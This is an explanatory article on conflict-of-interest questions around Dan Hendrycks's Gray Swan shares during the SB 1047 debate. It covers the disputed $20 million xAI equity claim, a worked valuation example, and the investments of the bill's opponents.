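The company wrote that Hendrycks "has decided to divest", which describes a plan. He told TechCrunch in August that he had divested, though he may have meant the decision rather than the completed transfer. In November 2024 he became an adviser to the data company Scale AI and said, "As with other advisory roles, I don't have any equity." If he was still advising Gray Swan, this implies that he had disposed of his stake within four months. However, he did not name Gray Swan, and no known filing or company announcement confirms the transfer.

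### The $20 million figure

The figure comes from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill. After the veto, Alexander wrote that Hendrycks "gave away ~$20 million in AI company equity" when "trolls" accused him of a conflict of interest.

Alexander then corrected this in a footnote. Hendrycks had divested from Gray Swan, but that stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million was equity in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which Hendrycks says he turned down.

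Alexander therefore combined two separate events. After public criticism, Hendrycks gave up Gray Swan shares that he owned. He says he also refused xAI shares, which he never owned. The $20 million figure rests on Hendrycks's own account, and Alexander did not give a date for the offer or explain how it was valued.

The words "gave away" come from the sentence that Alexander corrected, and the footnote says only that Hendrycks "divested", so they are not evidence that he donated his Gray Swan shares.

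The claim that Hendrycks held no xAI equity has better support, though most of it also comes from him. He told TIME that, to avoid conflicts of interest, he had no equity in the company and took a salary of $1 a year. SCAI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025), a contributor biography on a Singapore government website, gives the same terms. His Scale AI role paid $12 a year, which he described as 12 times his xAI pay.

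Hendrycks joined xAI in 2023. If he turned down the shares then, he did so before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, so the refusal was not a response to the Gray Swan dispute.

### A hypothetical example of what a stake could be worth

This example is hypothetical and does not estimate what Hendrycks owned. Suppose someone held 5% of Gray Swan just before the $40 million Series A in May 2026 and bought no shares in the round. The result depends on whether the reported $200 million valuation is post-money or pre-money:

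| | $200 million is post-money | $200 million is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Company's value before the new money | $160 million | $200 million |
| Company's value after the new money | $200 million | $240 million |
| Holder's share after the round | 4% | About 4.2% |
| Value of the holding | $8 million | $10 million |

In the post-money case, the new investors own 20% of the company, so the 5% holding falls by a fifth to 4%. In both cases the holding is worth 5% of the pre-money valuation, because the new investors pay for their own shares.

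These 2026 values leave out factors that would reduce what a 2024 shareholder ended up with. The company may have issued other shares to early investors or staff between July 2024 and the Series A. If those shares came to 20% of the company, someone who began with 5% would have had 4% just before the Series A, worth $6.4 million or $8 million. If investors have the right to be paid first in a sale, ordinary shares would also be worth less than the valuation implies.

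The same arithmetic supports Alexander's correction. A 10% stake would have been worth $20 million in July 2024 only if Gray Swan had been valued at $200 million in the month it launched its first products. That is the valuation reported for 2026, almost two years later.

### Did divesting remove the conflict?

Hendrycks's direct financial conflict ended when he disposed of his shares. After that, he would not have profited if SB 1047 had increased Gray Swan's sales, and as an unpaid adviser he had no salary at stake. The announcement did not rule out his accepting shares or a paid job later, but there is no evidence that he did.

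Some critics focused on the timing. One reader of Astral Codex Ten commented that Hendrycks "was caught with his hand in the cookie jar and only then divested". The order of events is right, but "caught" suggests that he was hiding the stake, and Gray Swan's website listed him as a co-founder when it launched. However, he had campaigned for the bill for months while the company was still avoiding publicity.

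Another reader objected to Alexander's word "trolls", since the critics may just have been pointing out an actual conflict. The objection is fair because, whatever their motives, the critics had identified a real financial interest, and the company responded by announcing that Hendrycks would give it up.

If Hendrycks refused equity as an adviser to xAI in 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest, he already understood the problem when he held shares in Gray Swan and campaigned for a bill that could affect its sales. A founder's shares create the same kind of conflict as an adviser's, and usually a larger one, though he may have seen the two cases differently because he had helped to found Gray Swan and founders normally own shares.

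Alexander defended Hendrycks by saying he had a reputation for being "incorruptible". The divestment somewhat supports this. Someone who backed the bill mainly for money would have had good reason to keep the shares and withdraw from the campaign, but Hendrycks gave up the shares and the CAIS Action Fund remained a sponsor of the bill. By then, though, critics had noticed the stake, and it had become a problem for the bill's supporters. His decision suggests that he cared more about the bill than the shares at that point, but it doesn't show what he would have done if nobody had noticed them.

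Alexander was not neutral. His post drew on anonymous sources who supported the bill, and its praise for Hendrycks originally relied on the mistaken $20 million claim. The xAI refusal may be better evidence of Hendrycks's character than the divestment, because he seems to have refused without public pressure, but that evidence depends on his own account.

### The ties that remained

Hendrycks could still want Gray Swan to succeed without owning any of it. He had helped found the company, its success would reflect well on him, and Gray Swan said it looked forward to "his continued contributions to our products and services".

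Gorrell's warning that Gray Swan's tests could become the industry's standard for safety was always the weaker part of the case against Hendrycks. Giving up his shares did not resolve that concern either, since an unpaid adviser can still influence how a company designs its tests.

The divestment covered only Hendrycks. The July statement did not mention Andy Zou, who also had links to CAIS and may have kept a stake. But Zou is not known to have worked on SB 1047, so any conflict of interest on his part would have been much weaker.

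Divesting also could not change the advice that Hendrycks and the Action Fund had already given. Legislators had a chance to reconsider that advice when they amended the bill in August, after the dispute became public. Hendrycks could have gone further by leaving the adviser role as well. Disclosing the stake before he testified would have let legislators consider it when judging his advice.

He may have left the role since. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported that the moderator of a New York Times event on 18 November 2026 said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. Constantin did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether Gray Swan was one of them.

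At the event, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest AI training runs. He said AI developers could use the time to make their models more secure and close jailbreaks, work that Gray Swan sells. A pause could also leave the company with fewer new models to test, so the effect on its sales is hard to predict. If Hendrycks had still owned shares, critics could have raised the same objection as in 2024.

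He also publicly accused Anthropic, a Gray Swan customer, of having no safety plan. Any loyalty he still felt to Gray Swan did not stop him from criticising one of its clients.

### The opponents' investments

Alexander also pointed to the financial interests of people who opposed the bill. Those interests matter to how fairly the public debate treated each side, but they would not excuse a conflict of interest on Hendrycks's part.

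The best example is Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who wrote an opinion article against the bill in Fortune. Alexander quoted the journalist Garrison Lovely's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, which said that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited Li's article mentioned her "billion-dollar AI startup". The startup's backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill.

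Fortune's profile *Fei-Fei Li* confirms the link to the firm. It reports that Li's company, World Labs, raised $230 million in initial funding, with Andreessen Horowitz as one of three lead investors. The profile does not show whether the opinion article disclosed this, so that part of the complaint is best attributed to Lovely, who also criticized the veto.

If Lovely is right, Li was in a similar position to Hendrycks before he divested. Both argued publicly about the bill while holding an interest in an AI company it might affect. Li's company, World Labs, had raised far more than Gray Swan is known to have raised by then, but Li did not sponsor the bill or help draft it. It is also uncertain whether World Labs would have trained a model expensive enough for the bill to cover.

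The complaint is weaker for other opponents. Venture capital firms invest in startups, so their interest was hardly hidden. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) already described the dispute as one between AI safety experts and some of the technology industry's top venture capitalists.

Alexander also speculated that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed the bill because she had large AI investments, but called this theory conspiratorial. Her investments were public enough that, as Alexander mentioned, some funds try to copy her stock picks. Ron Conway, an investor and a major donor to Governor Newsom, also had some AI investments, but according to Alexander, no more than many other people did.

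Alexander's evidence from the stock market makes the theory about Pelosi less likely. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law. If investors had expected it to cut the value of AI companies by 3%, the veto should have raised their share prices by about 1%. Instead, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Someone with shares in large technology companies therefore seems to have had little to gain from the veto. This evidence doesn't show whether Li stood to gain, because World Labs is private and has no daily share price.
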